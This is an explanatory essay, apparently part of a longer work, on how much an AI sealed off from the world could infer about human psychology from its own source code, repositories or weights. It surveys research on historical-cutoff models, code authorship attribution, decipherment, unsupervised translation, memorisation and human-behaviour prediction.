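Another way to test for discovery is to train a model only on old texts and see whether it can work out what scientists found later. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge from before 1911 and testing whether it could arrive at general relativity. The model would have a considerable head start, because by 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and his comparison of gravity to acceleration.

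Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a harder version called Machina Mirabilis. He trained a model on texts from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a journalist's report based on coverage in *Nature*. Hla described experimental results to the model, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity, he also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator.

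The model usually failed, and mostly imitated the language of its old books. But when told about the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta.

Some hints came from the training as well as the questions. Hla released several versions of the model under the name GPT-1900, and the notes for one of them, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describe training it to reason about results that 19th-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and the light that hot objects give off. So someone who knew the later physics had picked out the important puzzles for the model and trained it to look for what was wrong with the old physics.

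It is also hard to keep later knowledge out of these models. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, that version was trained on physics texts from up to 1905, although Max Planck had introduced the quantum in 1900. According to the notes for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard model had been trained on some later data, and this version started from a cleaner model.

The largest of these models in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. 张 reports that the model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s, although Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of later knowledge "by construction". 张 also reports that some of the historical sources had wrong dates or digitisation errors.

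Levine and colleagues measured how hard it was for their model to predict short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The difficulty rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several models on texts from before and after their cutoff dates. The later texts required 41 percent more bits per character from talkie and 30 percent more from a model whose training data stops in 1913. Some of this difference must come from new names and changes in style, so it doesn't measure how well the models could anticipate discoveries.

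In a more encouraging test, Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 texts some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. With up to 100 attempts at each problem, the models wrote some correct programs. This is almost the reverse of the isolated AI's task. The models' training texts included a great deal by and about people but nothing about digital computers, yet the models could begin to write code after seeing a few examples. The isolated AI knows about code and would have to learn about people without any examples of them.

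### What the failures can tell us

Removing modern texts also leaves less to train on, which is a basic problem for these experiments. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists two other models whose training texts stop at dates between 1913 and 1946, one trained on 54 billion tokens and the other on 80 billion. Even talkie's 260 billion tokens are at most a few percent of what a leading model is trained on. When such a model fails to find relativity, it may lack the evidence, or it may have trained on too little text to be good at physics.

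Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that the obstacle is more fundamental. In Zahavy's account, a language model given Einstein's starting assumptions could probably deduce the consequences of general relativity. But it couldn't deduce the assumptions themselves, because deduction starts from them, and it couldn't reach them by generalising from observations, because there were too few in 1915. Einstein needed abduction, the invention of a new explanation for puzzling facts, and Zahavy considers language models "structurally incapable" of it.

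The point about scarce data is right, and it also applies to the isolated AI, which would have to come up with the idea of something like grief before it could look for signs of it. But Zahavy's paper is an argument, not an experiment, and "incapable" is too strong. Hla's model made at least a small leap with its pulses of light, though with plenty of help, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs show that far more capable systems can find new approaches in mathematics.

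*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests a cleaner test, in which researchers invent artificial worlds with hidden laws and see whether an AI can discover those laws. No old book could reveal them, and developers wouldn't have to limit the AI's capability. In a similar test closer to the thought experiment, simulated creatures with known habits could write programs, and an AI could try to infer the habits from the programs.

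### More ideas than anyone can test

AI seems to be helping more with producing ideas than with checking them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas. The isolated AI would have an extreme form of this problem because, unlike an ordinary researcher, it could check its ideas only against its own code.

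### What a factor of five means for the isolated AI

The factor of 5.17 compares a good method with a wasteful one, so it doesn't show that enough computing makes any file five times as informative. All the information was already in the 200 million tokens, and the standard method failed to use much of it. A better learner may beat today's methods by a far larger factor, but the data-processing inequality still limits it to the information in the data.

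Suppose the isolated AI's file contains 80 bits of evidence about its makers' psychology, and an inefficient reader would find only 16. A reader five times as efficient could find all 80, but no reader could find more than that.

The systems in these experiments also had data about the thing they were learning. Kim and colleagues' models trained on web text to predict web text, and the orbit networks trained on the motion of planets. Even Hla's model had trained on thousands of descriptions of how light and matter behave before it had to produce a new theory of them. The isolated AI has only a program that people wrote, so what it could learn about people from unlimited thinking depends on how much information about themselves programmers leave in their code.

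## What program code reveals about the people who wrote it

Programmers leave plenty of information about themselves in their code, but most of it is about how they differ from one another. The isolated AI mainly needs to know what humans have in common, and evidence of that is much harder to find in a program.

### Reading code and introspection

A program doesn't normally read its own source code, as someone in the 2010 forum exchange suspected. A compiler usually translates the source code into instructions for the processor, and the source code stays on the programmers' computers. Even in languages where the source code is distributed with the program, the program reads it only if a programmer has written code to open that file.

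The isolated AI would learn different things from introspection than from reading its archived copy. By watching itself work, it might notice that it always tries short proofs before long ones, which may be hard to see from the code. But in doing so it would never come across a comment (a programmer's note to human readers, which the computer ignores) or a routine that its makers wrote and later switched off.

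The AI can also check its understanding of the file against its own behaviour. If it works through the instructions step by step and the results keep matching those of its own thinking, it has almost certainly worked out the programming language and confirmed that the code is its own. It can't check its understanding of the comments this way, because they don't affect what the program does.

### What the archive might contain

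The fullest kind of archive is a repository, which stores every version of a program along with each change's date, author and short explanation.

The AI could learn a lot from the dates of the changes alone. If they include the local time and its difference from a standard clock, as they do in Git, the most widely used system, the AI would find that changes almost stop for several hours in every 24, at about the same local time even for programmers whose clocks are nine hours apart. It could infer that its makers live in different places on a rotating planet and rest once per rotation. They might not sleep, since creatures that couldn't see in the dark would leave the same gaps. Work would also slow down on two days in every seven, and because this pattern has no obvious astronomical cause, the AI might suspect a custom.

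A repository also contains the makers' mistakes next to their corrections. *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code* examined about 7,139 bug fixes in 10 Java projects. Faulty code tended to be less predictable to a statistical model than other code, and it became more predictable as programmers fixed it. An AI could also study the kinds of mistakes its makers made. If they often changed a rule in one place and forgot a copy of it 2,000 lines away, they probably couldn't keep the whole program in mind.

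If the engineers archived only the source code, without its history or comments, the AI would have only the names, numbers and layout of the final version, and no record of the mistakes its makers caught.

A compiled file with the names removed reveals even less about its programmers. *Decaf* (2026), a paper on turning compiled programs back into readable code, notes that compilation loses the names programmers chose and can hide their design decisions. For example, code that stores two whole numbers in a record can produce the same instructions as code that stores them in a list. Language models can often guess suitable names because they have seen an enormous amount of human code. The isolated AI hasn't, so it would have nothing to base its guesses on.

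### Signs of limited minds

The most revealing thing about the names in source code may be that programmers use them at all, since a compiled program runs just as well without them. Programmers who write `temperature` instead of a memory address presumably need help remembering what is stored there, or expect someone else to read the code. An AI could conclude this without knowing what any of the names mean.

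Short functions also suggest that a program's makers have limited memory. A function is a named piece of code that does one job, and programmers often split a long task into many of them. People can hold only a handful of things in mind at once, so they understand a program more easily in small pieces. But small pieces are also easier to reuse and test, which would be useful to makers with excellent memories too. Human programmers also vary a lot in how long they make their functions. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) counts functions relative to the length of a file because the preference for long or short ones helps to tell programmers apart. Function length is therefore a rather noisy measure of what people have in common.

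Checks against the makers' own mistakes are better evidence. Programs often check for situations that should be impossible, and a repository usually includes separate tests to confirm that the code works. Makers who never made mistakes would have little reason to write these. Some checks have other purposes, such as catching faulty hardware, but a test that compares a function's answer with the correct one is hard to explain unless somebody thought the function might be wrong.

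A password check suggests that there are several agents who want different things, and that some of them would pretend to be someone else if they could. This may be the clearest evidence about social life in ordinary source code, and an AI could understand it without knowing the makers' language. The AI would still have to work out whether the impostors were members of the makers' species, rival machines or something else.

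### Ten fingers and a calendar

Source code usually writes numbers in decimal, with ten different digits, so the AI can learn that its makers count in tens without looking for round numbers. A compiled file stores numbers in binary, but 1,000 still appears more often than it would if the makers counted in eights. The AI would need a theory of how bodies affect counting to infer from this that its makers have ten fingers. The code would also contain exceptions, such as 60, 24 and 7, which come from clocks and calendars.

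The calendar is a surprisingly rich source. Programs that handle dates usually contain the rule for leap years: add a day every fourth year, except in years divisible by 100, unless they are also divisible by 400. Over 400 years this adds 97 days, so the average year has:

365 + 97/400 = 365.2425 days

An AI that had worked out some astronomy might well realise that nobody would invent a rule as complicated as the one for leap years except to keep a calendar in step with a planet's orbit. From the rule, it could calculate the number of days in its makers' year to about one part in a million, which gives it roughly 20 bits of information about where they live. That is a lot to get from three lines of code, and the rule survives compilation. But all 20 bits are about the planet, so they add almost nothing to an account of human psychology unless the length of a year affects how creatures feel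 about one another.

### Signs of a team

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations design systems whose structure copies their own lines of communication, an idea now known as Conway's law. If three teams build a program, it will probably have three main parts, with the clumsiest connections between the parts whose teams talked least. An AI might try to infer the teams from the program, but a program can also have three parts because it has three jobs to do.

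Differences in style could help an AI work out whether different people wrote different parts of its code. *Unsupervised authorship attribution* (Fifield, Follan and Lunde, 2015) describes a way to divide a text among unknown authors without other samples of their writing. It groups similar passages together in several independent ways and combines the results. The method is for prose, but an AI could try something similar on code. If the layout and naming habits changed exactly where one part of the program ended and the next began, different people probably wrote the two parts.

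The AI would then know that it had, say, five makers with different habits, but not who they were. The labels that Fifield and colleagues' method gives to authors are "just integers, not tied to any real personal identity".

### How predictable code is

*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) measured how regular human code is. The researchers noted that people could say almost anything in English but mostly say simple, repetitive things, partly because of their mental limits and the demands of daily life, and suspected that the same was true of programs.

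To test this, they used n-gram models, which predict the next word or symbol from the few before it by counting what followed the same sequence elsewhere. After `for(i=0;i<10`, a programmer will nearly always write `;i++)`. The researchers removed the comments from 10 Java projects, trained a model on 90 percent of each, and measured, in bits, how unpredictable the symbols in the remaining 10 percent were on average. As the models took more of the preceding words into account, the figure for English text fell to just under 8 bits, which is about as uncertain as a choice among 256 equally likely words. For some of the code it fell below 2 bits, the uncertainty of a choice among four.

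Part of the difference must come from Java itself, which has a much stricter grammar than English. So Hindle and colleagues trained a model on one project and tested it on the other nine. The model always did worse on those nine than on the project it was trained on, which shows that each project has habits that the language doesn't impose.

Because code is predictable, an isolated AI would have less to learn from it than its size suggests. If a megabyte of code contains 200,000 symbols and a well-trained reader finds only 2 bits of surprise in each, the file holds about 400,000 bits that the reader couldn't have predicted, out of the 8 million its size allows. The predictable part is still evidence for a reader who doesn't yet know human habits, but the thousandth repetition of the same loop adds little.

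The regularity of the code might be a clue to its maker's limits, since a maker with a perfect memory and plenty of time could have written a shorter program with fewer repetitions. But repetition can also come from copying, automatic tools or a sensible preference for methods that already work. Hindle and colleagues knew that human limits were a plausible explanation because they already knew about humans.

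### Recognising a programmer

Researchers have had much more success at working out which person wrote a program. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which thousands of people solved the same problems, so differences in the code reflected the programmers more than the task. They turned each program into a tree that shows how its parts fit together, with an instruction such as "if" branching into the condition and what to do when it holds. They then measured about 120,000 features of the trees, the words and the layout, and found that 928 of them mattered most. Only 1 percent of those 928 concerned layout, so a tool that tidied the spacing would not have hidden the programmers.

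Given code samples from 1,600 programmers, one system correctly named the author of a new program about 94 percent of the time. Identifying one person among 1,600 takes 10.6 bits of information, and Fano's inequality implies that a system this accurate must extract at least 9.6 of them from the code. Skilled programmers were easier to recognise than less skilled ones.

Compilation removes some of a programmer's style, but not all of it. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015) identified the author of a compiled program among 100 candidates with 96 percent accuracy, and among 600 with 83 percent. Removing the names left in the compiled programs reduced accuracy by 24 percent in the 100-candidate test. The code recovered from the compiled programs didn't look much like the original, but a model trained on pairs of original and compiled programs could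 reconstruct many of the original's stylistic features.

These results depend on labelled samples, which are other programs whose authors the researchers already knew. Caliskan and colleagues write that their method is "inoperable if samples are not available". Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026) reviewed 47 studies in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* and found that most research in the field is also about identifying which person on a known list wrote a program. The isolated AI has no such list and no other programs to compare with its own code.

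Identifying who wrote a program can be much less accurate outside contests, even with samples of each programmer's code. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, trained a language model for code on contest entries and got 92.6 percent accuracy with 10 programmers and 70.7 percent with 1,000. When they trained it the same way on coursework by 690 students, it was right 0.2 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing. The students were beginners whose habits were still changing, and they wrote short programs to the same instructions. The model also had little to learn from, with only three or four programs per student.

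One line of work does not use labelled samples. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose language models two programs and asked whether the same person had written both. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.78. With one sample from each of 500 programmers, the models also picked the right author 65 percent of the time, using a kind of tournament between candidates. But training on a vast amount of human text and code had already given these models information about how programmers tend to vary.

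The thought experiment has a deeper problem than the missing samples. A system that tells programmers apart relies on how they differ, so it can't use anything they all do. An AI that wants to learn about the species has to find the features that human programmers share and other makers would lack, but nobody has programs by other species to compare with human ones.

The nearest substitute is code by language models. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) found that a trained system could accurately identify which of several models had written a C program, so the models have distinct styles. However, they learned to program from human examples, and they use decimal numbers and descriptive names because people do. If a language model had written part of the isolated AI's code, the AI would find human habits there indirectly, and it might mistake the model's quirks for human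 ones.

### Four clues in ten lines

A small example shows how the AI might weigh such clues. This program decides whether a fan should be on:

```
MAX_TEMPERATURE = 30
MIN_POSSIBLE = -273
def is_too_hot(temperature):
    return temperature > MAX_TEMPERATURE
def control_fan(temperature):
    if temperature < MIN_POSSIBLE:
        raise ValueError("Impossible reading")
    if is_too_hot(temperature):
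        return "on"
    return "off"
```

The source code has well under 100 symbols, which is too few to identify its author. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) studied 463 developers and found that pieces of code with fewer than 200 symbols carry too little information about style. But this source code may still reveal something about the kind of mind that wrote it.

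The program's makers might be able to keep only a few things in mind at once, as people do, or they might be able to keep thousands. Four clues in the program favour the first hypothesis. The probabilities in the table are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

| Clue | Probability if makers have small memories | Probability if makers have large memories | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
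| Descriptive names | 72% | 24% | 3 | 1.6 |
| A check for an impossible reading | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Two short functions instead of one | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Limits defined by name at the top | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1.0 |

If the clues are independent under each hypothesis, the ratios multiply to 30 and the bits add up to 4.9. An AI that started with odds of 1 to 4 in favor of small memories would end at 7.5 to 1, a probability of 88 percent.

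But the clues probably aren't independent. Suppose that all four come from a single custom of writing code that strangers can easily read. Let 80 percent of makers with small memories have this custom and 20 percent of makers with large ones. Makers with the custom produce the four clues with probabilities of 88, 60, 70 and 70 percent, in the order of the table, and makers without it do so with probabilities of 8, 10, 20 and 20 percent. Memory has no further effect. These figures give exactly the percentages in the table, but the probability of seeing all four clues together is now:

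small memories: 0.8 × (0.88 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7) + 0.2 × (0.08 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.207

large memories: 0.2 × (0.88 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.08 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.052

The likelihood ratio is about 4, or 2 bits, so the AI should put the probability of small memories at only 50 percent. More tidy code would make the AI surer that its makers have the custom, but it would never provide more than 2 bits of evidence about their memories, because the custom is only four times as common among makers with small memories as among other makers.

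To do better, the AI needs a clue with a separate cause, such as a repository full of cases the programmers forgot to handle. It also needs to estimate the probabilities, and those estimates depend on its prior over possible makers and how they would behave.

### Words without a key

Some of the most useful evidence about human psychology in an archive would be in words. Suppose that another program contains this line:

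```
if user.angry: offer_refund(user)
```

A human who reads code that offers a refund to an angry user learns that people get angry, that businesses care about this, and that money may calm angry customers down. The isolated AI learns only that `user` can be in a state called `angry`, and that the program then runs `offer_refund`. It can't tell from this whether the user is a person or a pump, or whether the refund is money or a drop of oil.

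The AI can work out some names from what the program does with them. If `pi` stands for 3.14159 and a function called `sort` puts lists in order, the AI can use mathematics to infer what both names mean. Physics might occasionally help too. An AI that noticed the lower limit of −273 in the fan program might think of absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, though many other quantities have a lower limit. The AI can't work out `angry` this way, because the program itself does nothing that amounts to being angry.

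The history of decipherment gives some idea of how hard this is. Linear B is a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Greece that nobody could read for about fifty years after its discovery. Scholars including Alice Kober and Michael Ventris found patterns in how the signs changed from word to word. In 1952 Ventris announced on BBC radio that the language was Greek, as Judson recounts in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*. Familiar words such as *poimēn* (shepherd) then appeared in what turned out to be lists of workers and goods. Even though the language is now known, nearly one-sixth of the signs are still undeciphered.

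Linear A, an older script from Crete, shares about 60 signs with Linear B, so scholars can guess the pronunciation of much of it, but not the meaning. The language has no agreed living or ancient relative, and many of the texts are only inventories. The engineer Tom Di Mino claims to have read it, and experts at two universities were reviewing his claim, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of his. Even his solution depends on a related language, since he thinks the language of Linear A was an ancestor of biblical Hebrew. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that a claim to have decoded the script of the ancient Indus civilisation is also disputed.

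Unlike the isolated AI, the decipherers were human and knew that palaces keep lists, that sheep need shepherds and that wheels come in sets. They still couldn't read Linear A, so an AI without this knowledge will have a hard time with English comments. However, an archive could contain far more text than the surviving Linear A tablets, and much of it would be about software, which the AI understands.

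### Translation without a dictionary

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when translation is possible in principle without any examples paired with their translations. The hope is to translate sperm whale calls into English this way. The translator needs many recorded calls and a prior that assigns a plausibility to any English translation. It then tries every permitted mapping from calls to English and picks the one that makes the translations most plausible overall.

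Suppose an English speaker knows that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks and herring eat tiny shrimp-like animals. They find three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. The word *bwytaodd* is in all three, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in "sharks eat sharks", so *siarc* means "shark". The other animal that sharks eat is salmon, so *eog* means "salmon". Salmon eat herring, so *bennog* means "herring".

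The puzzle works because the English speaker already knows who eats whom. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let the foreign language describe r things, which are among n things that the translator knows about. Let d be the average number of facts that connect each thing to the others, m the number of foreign sentences, and α the agreement between the two sets of facts, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they match. With 99 percent probability, the share of sentences that the best-scoring translator gets wrong is at most a constant times:

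log n / (α² × d) + (1/α) × √(r × log n / m)

More sentences reduce the second term but don't affect the first. Halving α makes the first term four times as large, and if α is 0 the formula gives no guarantee. A language with more interconnected facts, and so a larger d, needs less agreement. Simulations with randomly generated languages supported this result, which is the most encouraging part of the theory for the isolated AI.

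α would be close to 1 for the mathematical part of the AI's archive, because sorting and square roots work the same way for everyone. But the AI doesn't know any facts about human life to match with the comments in the part about people. It might guess some by reasoning about how intelligent species evolve, but α would then depend on how good the guesses were. The theorem also doesn't cover how long it would take to find the best translator.

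Goldwasser and colleagues point out that whales may talk about things for which English has no words, so a perfect translator might have to write "(something about echolocation)". The isolated AI could similarly translate `angry` as "(some state of a user)", which would be correct but almost useless for understanding anger. It could also get the meaning wrong without noticing. Goldwasser and colleagues note that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

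*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) is part of related research on languages that artificial agents develop among themselves. Large language models learn to use words like "angry" sensibly from text alone, but they train on billions of sentences about people. A repository might have a few thousand comments, mostly about software, so the AI would be learning about anger from remarks like "this function makes me angry".

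### Sleep, lies and grief

How far the AI gets depends on which archive it has and which grade of knowledge it is after.

| | Full repository | Bare source | Compiled file without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of makers | They err, notice it and make corrections, and several of them work together | They need names and expect mistakes | They probably expect mistakes |
| Knowledge of the species | They rest once a day and count in tens, and some would impersonate others | They count in tens, and some would impersonate others | They may count in tens, and some may impersonate others |
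| Knowledge of particulars | Who changed what and when, and the length of the planet's year | The project's habits and the length of the planet's year | The length of the planet's year and blurred traces of style |

The engineers outside might ask the AI whether its makers sleep, lie to one another and grieve for their dead. With a full repository, the AI could infer that they very probably sleep, or at least rest daily. It could also say with some confidence that they expect deceit, because so much of their code checks that people are who they claim to be, but it would have much less idea what they lie about besides their identity.

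Grief is much harder to infer from code. The change history might show that someone made changes almost every day for ten years and then stopped, but a change of job could leave the same record. Programmers do sometimes dedicate a new version to a colleague who has died, which a human reader would understand at once. The isolated AI would probably read "in memory of" as a remark about storage, because "memory" means storage everywhere else in the file.

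## What learned weights reveal

A language model that found "in memory of" in a change history would probably recognise a tribute to a dead colleague, because its training text included many obituaries and dedications. That knowledge is in its weights, not in the program that trained it. Most of today's leading AI systems are built around language models, so the answer to the original question is different for them than for the isolated AI.

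### A short program and a very large file

The program that trains a language model can be short. nanoGPT, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2022, can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 with about 600 lines of code, or roughly 30 kilobytes. Companies need far more code to coordinate thousands of processors, but the weights are still much larger. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion weights that take up about 140 gigabytes, more than four million times as much space as nanoGPT.

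The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to make the model better at predicting the next token. After "She hadn't spoken to her brother since the", a model predicts better if it gives "funeral" or "argument" a higher probability than "spoon". Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to reflect a good deal about human behavior, including why people stop speaking to each other.

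The trained weights depend on the program, the training text and some random numbers. By the data-processing inequality, they can't hold more information about people than those inputs do together, but the text alone holds an enormous amount. AlphaZero's chess weights came from a program, random numbers and the rules of the game. Someone who studied them for years could learn a lot about chess, but nothing about human players beyond what the rules and the program already contained.

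### How many bits a weight can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information language models can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. If a trained model's predictions allow a string to be recorded in 100 bits, the model must store the other 604.

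The researchers gave each model more and more strings until the amount of information it stored stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, and the average across models was roughly 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits added no usable storage.

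For Llama 3.1 70B, this gives:

70 billion weights × 3.6 bits ≈ 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes

This is a rough figure, since the largest model in the random-string test had only 20 million weights. Other methods give lower numbers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits from a test with random labels. But even 0.8 bits per weight would give Llama 56 billion bits, which is 7,000 times the capacity of a one-megabyte program.

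Llama's training text had about 15 trillion tokens, so even at 3.6 bits per weight the model has room for only one bit per 60 tokens, which is too little to memorise most of that text. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual passages until they run out of room, then start to rely on patterns that many passages share. They count only the stored passages as memorisation and call the use of shared patterns generalisation. Those patterns are information about the process that produced the text.

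People write ordinary text, so for an AI trying to understand its makers, what a model generalises from that text is more useful than what it memorises. The AI can learn that people grieve without remembering any particular obituary.

### Getting whole books back out

Models memorise some texts almost word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this test every 10 characters through the whole book.

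They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 percent. Because the probabilities of the 50 tokens multiply, a model has to give each token about 87 percent on average to pass. As a check, the researchers also tested books published after the models were trained, and only copyright notices and popular quotations passed.

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages covering about 96 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, compared with less than 1 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a lesser-known fantasy novel. For *The Alchemist*, its figure was 49 percent, compared with 4 and 6 percent for two models of similar size from other companies.

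Cooper and colleagues then tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama. They started it with only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used about 100 lines of standard code to feed its output back to it. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program supplied the next chapter heading. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

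The researchers could recognise a success because they had a copy of the book to compare it with. An AI that had never seen the book couldn't tell a memorised chapter from one the model had made up. But this may not matter much for learning about people, because an invented chapter in which a boy envies his cousin's birthday presents still draws on what the model has learned about children, families and envy.

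The memorised books are a skewed sample, however. They are often very popular, and passages that many websites quote turn up in models from several companies. A reader who relied on these books alone might mistake things that are common in popular fiction for things that are common in real life.

### Working back to the training data

Recovering the training data from the weights is harder when nobody knows what the data was. Researchers have reconstructed training pictures from some image networks by adjusting trial pictures a little at a time. This doesn't work directly for text, because one word can't be changed gradually into another.

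Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched for a substitute instead. They considered a model that someone had fine-tuned, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, and assumed that they had its weights from both before and after. Every document would push the weights in a particular direction if the model trained on it. The method goes through a large public collection and picks documents whose combined push points the same way as the actual change:

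choose the documents that maximise: (sum of their pushes) · (weights after − weights before)

The dot product measures how closely the two directions align. To test the selection, the researchers trained a new model on 1,000 of the selected documents, using labels from the fine-tuned model. They then compared it with models trained on random documents and on the real data.

| Task | Random documents | Selected documents | Real data |
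|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news into 4 topics | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Telling good film reviews from bad | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The method worked well for news and much less well for the other two tasks. Even for news, the selected documents were hardly more similar to the real ones than random documents were. The candidates were Wikipedia passages, so the method found texts that had much the same effect on the model in training, but it did not recover the originals.

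It also needs a large supply of human writing to choose from. Engineers who sealed an AI away from the world wouldn't give it that writing, and if they did, the AI could learn about people by reading it.

### Predicting what people will choose

A model can store a lot of text about people without predicting them well. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this in *Centaur* (2024), which was published in *Nature* in 2025. They turned 160 psychology experiments into written transcripts recording more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how much each choice pays. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the transcripts and called the resulting model Centaur.

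They held back a tenth of the participants and checked how much probability Centaur gave to each choice those people actually made. The score was the average of −ln(probability), so lower is better:

- Centaur scored 0.44, as if it had given every actual choice a probability of 64 percent.
- Psychologists' own models, each designed for a particular kind of task, scored 0.56, or 57 percent.
- Llama before fine-tuning scored 0.58, or 56 percent.

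Llama's score is the most relevant here. Llama had only learned to predict text and had no special training on the experiments, but on average it predicted participants' choices almost as well as models that experts had designed for the purpose and fitted to other participants' choices.

Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama did in experiments that differed from those in its training. One experiment replaced a story about spaceships with a story about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a two-option task, and another tested logical reasoning, which the training experiments had not covered.

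The scores need careful interpretation. The models could see each participant's earlier choices, which made later ones easier to predict. Someone who has chosen the left-hand machine nine times will probably choose it again. Many participants also came from Western, educated populations. And choosing between slot machines is a small part of human psychology, so these scores don't show whether a model understands grief.

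*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that Centaur is on its way to being a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur provides no mechanism for how people make their choices, and it would probably do well on any data with some statistical regularity, including data unrelated to humans.

This is a good objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind. It is weaker against the claim that a language model knows a lot about people, because the isolated AI's test was to answer questions about its makers correctly and with sensible confidence. A person can be an excellent judge of character without a theory of cognition. However, a model that predicts well without the right mechanism can still fail in unfamiliar situations, as did the network that predicted orbits but not forces, so we should trust a model's knowledge of people most where its training text covers similar cases.

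### Reading the numbers themselves

A language model uses its weights to answer questions but doesn't read them, so an AI that had to learn about people by studying a list of weights would face a very different task. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do something like this with small networks. They printed out the weights of networks that had learned to play simple video games and asked Astra which game each one played. Without any tools, Astra identified all four games correctly, and it was 99 percent confident about Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

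The test gave Astra a lot of help. *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) points out that each network input corresponded to a square on the screen and had a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of code could turn the first layer of weights into a map of the squares that mattered. For Breakout, the map shows the player moving along a line at the bottom, which many people would recognise.

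*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) removed this clue in a replication with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The new networks played Atari games by reading the console's 128 bytes of memory, which aren't laid out like a picture. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It always identified Pong and Freeway but never Ms. Pac-Man.

Claude usually began by finding the few bytes with unusually large weights. It then remembered from published lists which byte holds the player's position in Pong. Kundu counts the first step as reading and the second as recall. An isolated AI might manage the first step, but it wouldn't know about Pong or the lists.

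Another of Kundu's experiments is more relevant to what weights reveal about people. Claude received the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on English, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on Python code. It could analyse the weights with a computer but couldn't run the models. In all 15 attempts, it identified a part of the network that continues repeated text by copying what came next the first time. But when asked what language the model had learned, it answered "English" every time.

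Claude had measured a useful clue, the number of characters each model seemed to distinguish. The count was 75 to 100 for the Python model and only 26 to 38 for the other two, but Claude interpreted every count as English. Astra had correctly named the language in all six attempts on similar models, so the task is possible. The copying mechanism has a recognisable mathematical form whatever the text is about, so an isolated AI could perhaps discover it too. The weights contained much less evidence about who had written the text.

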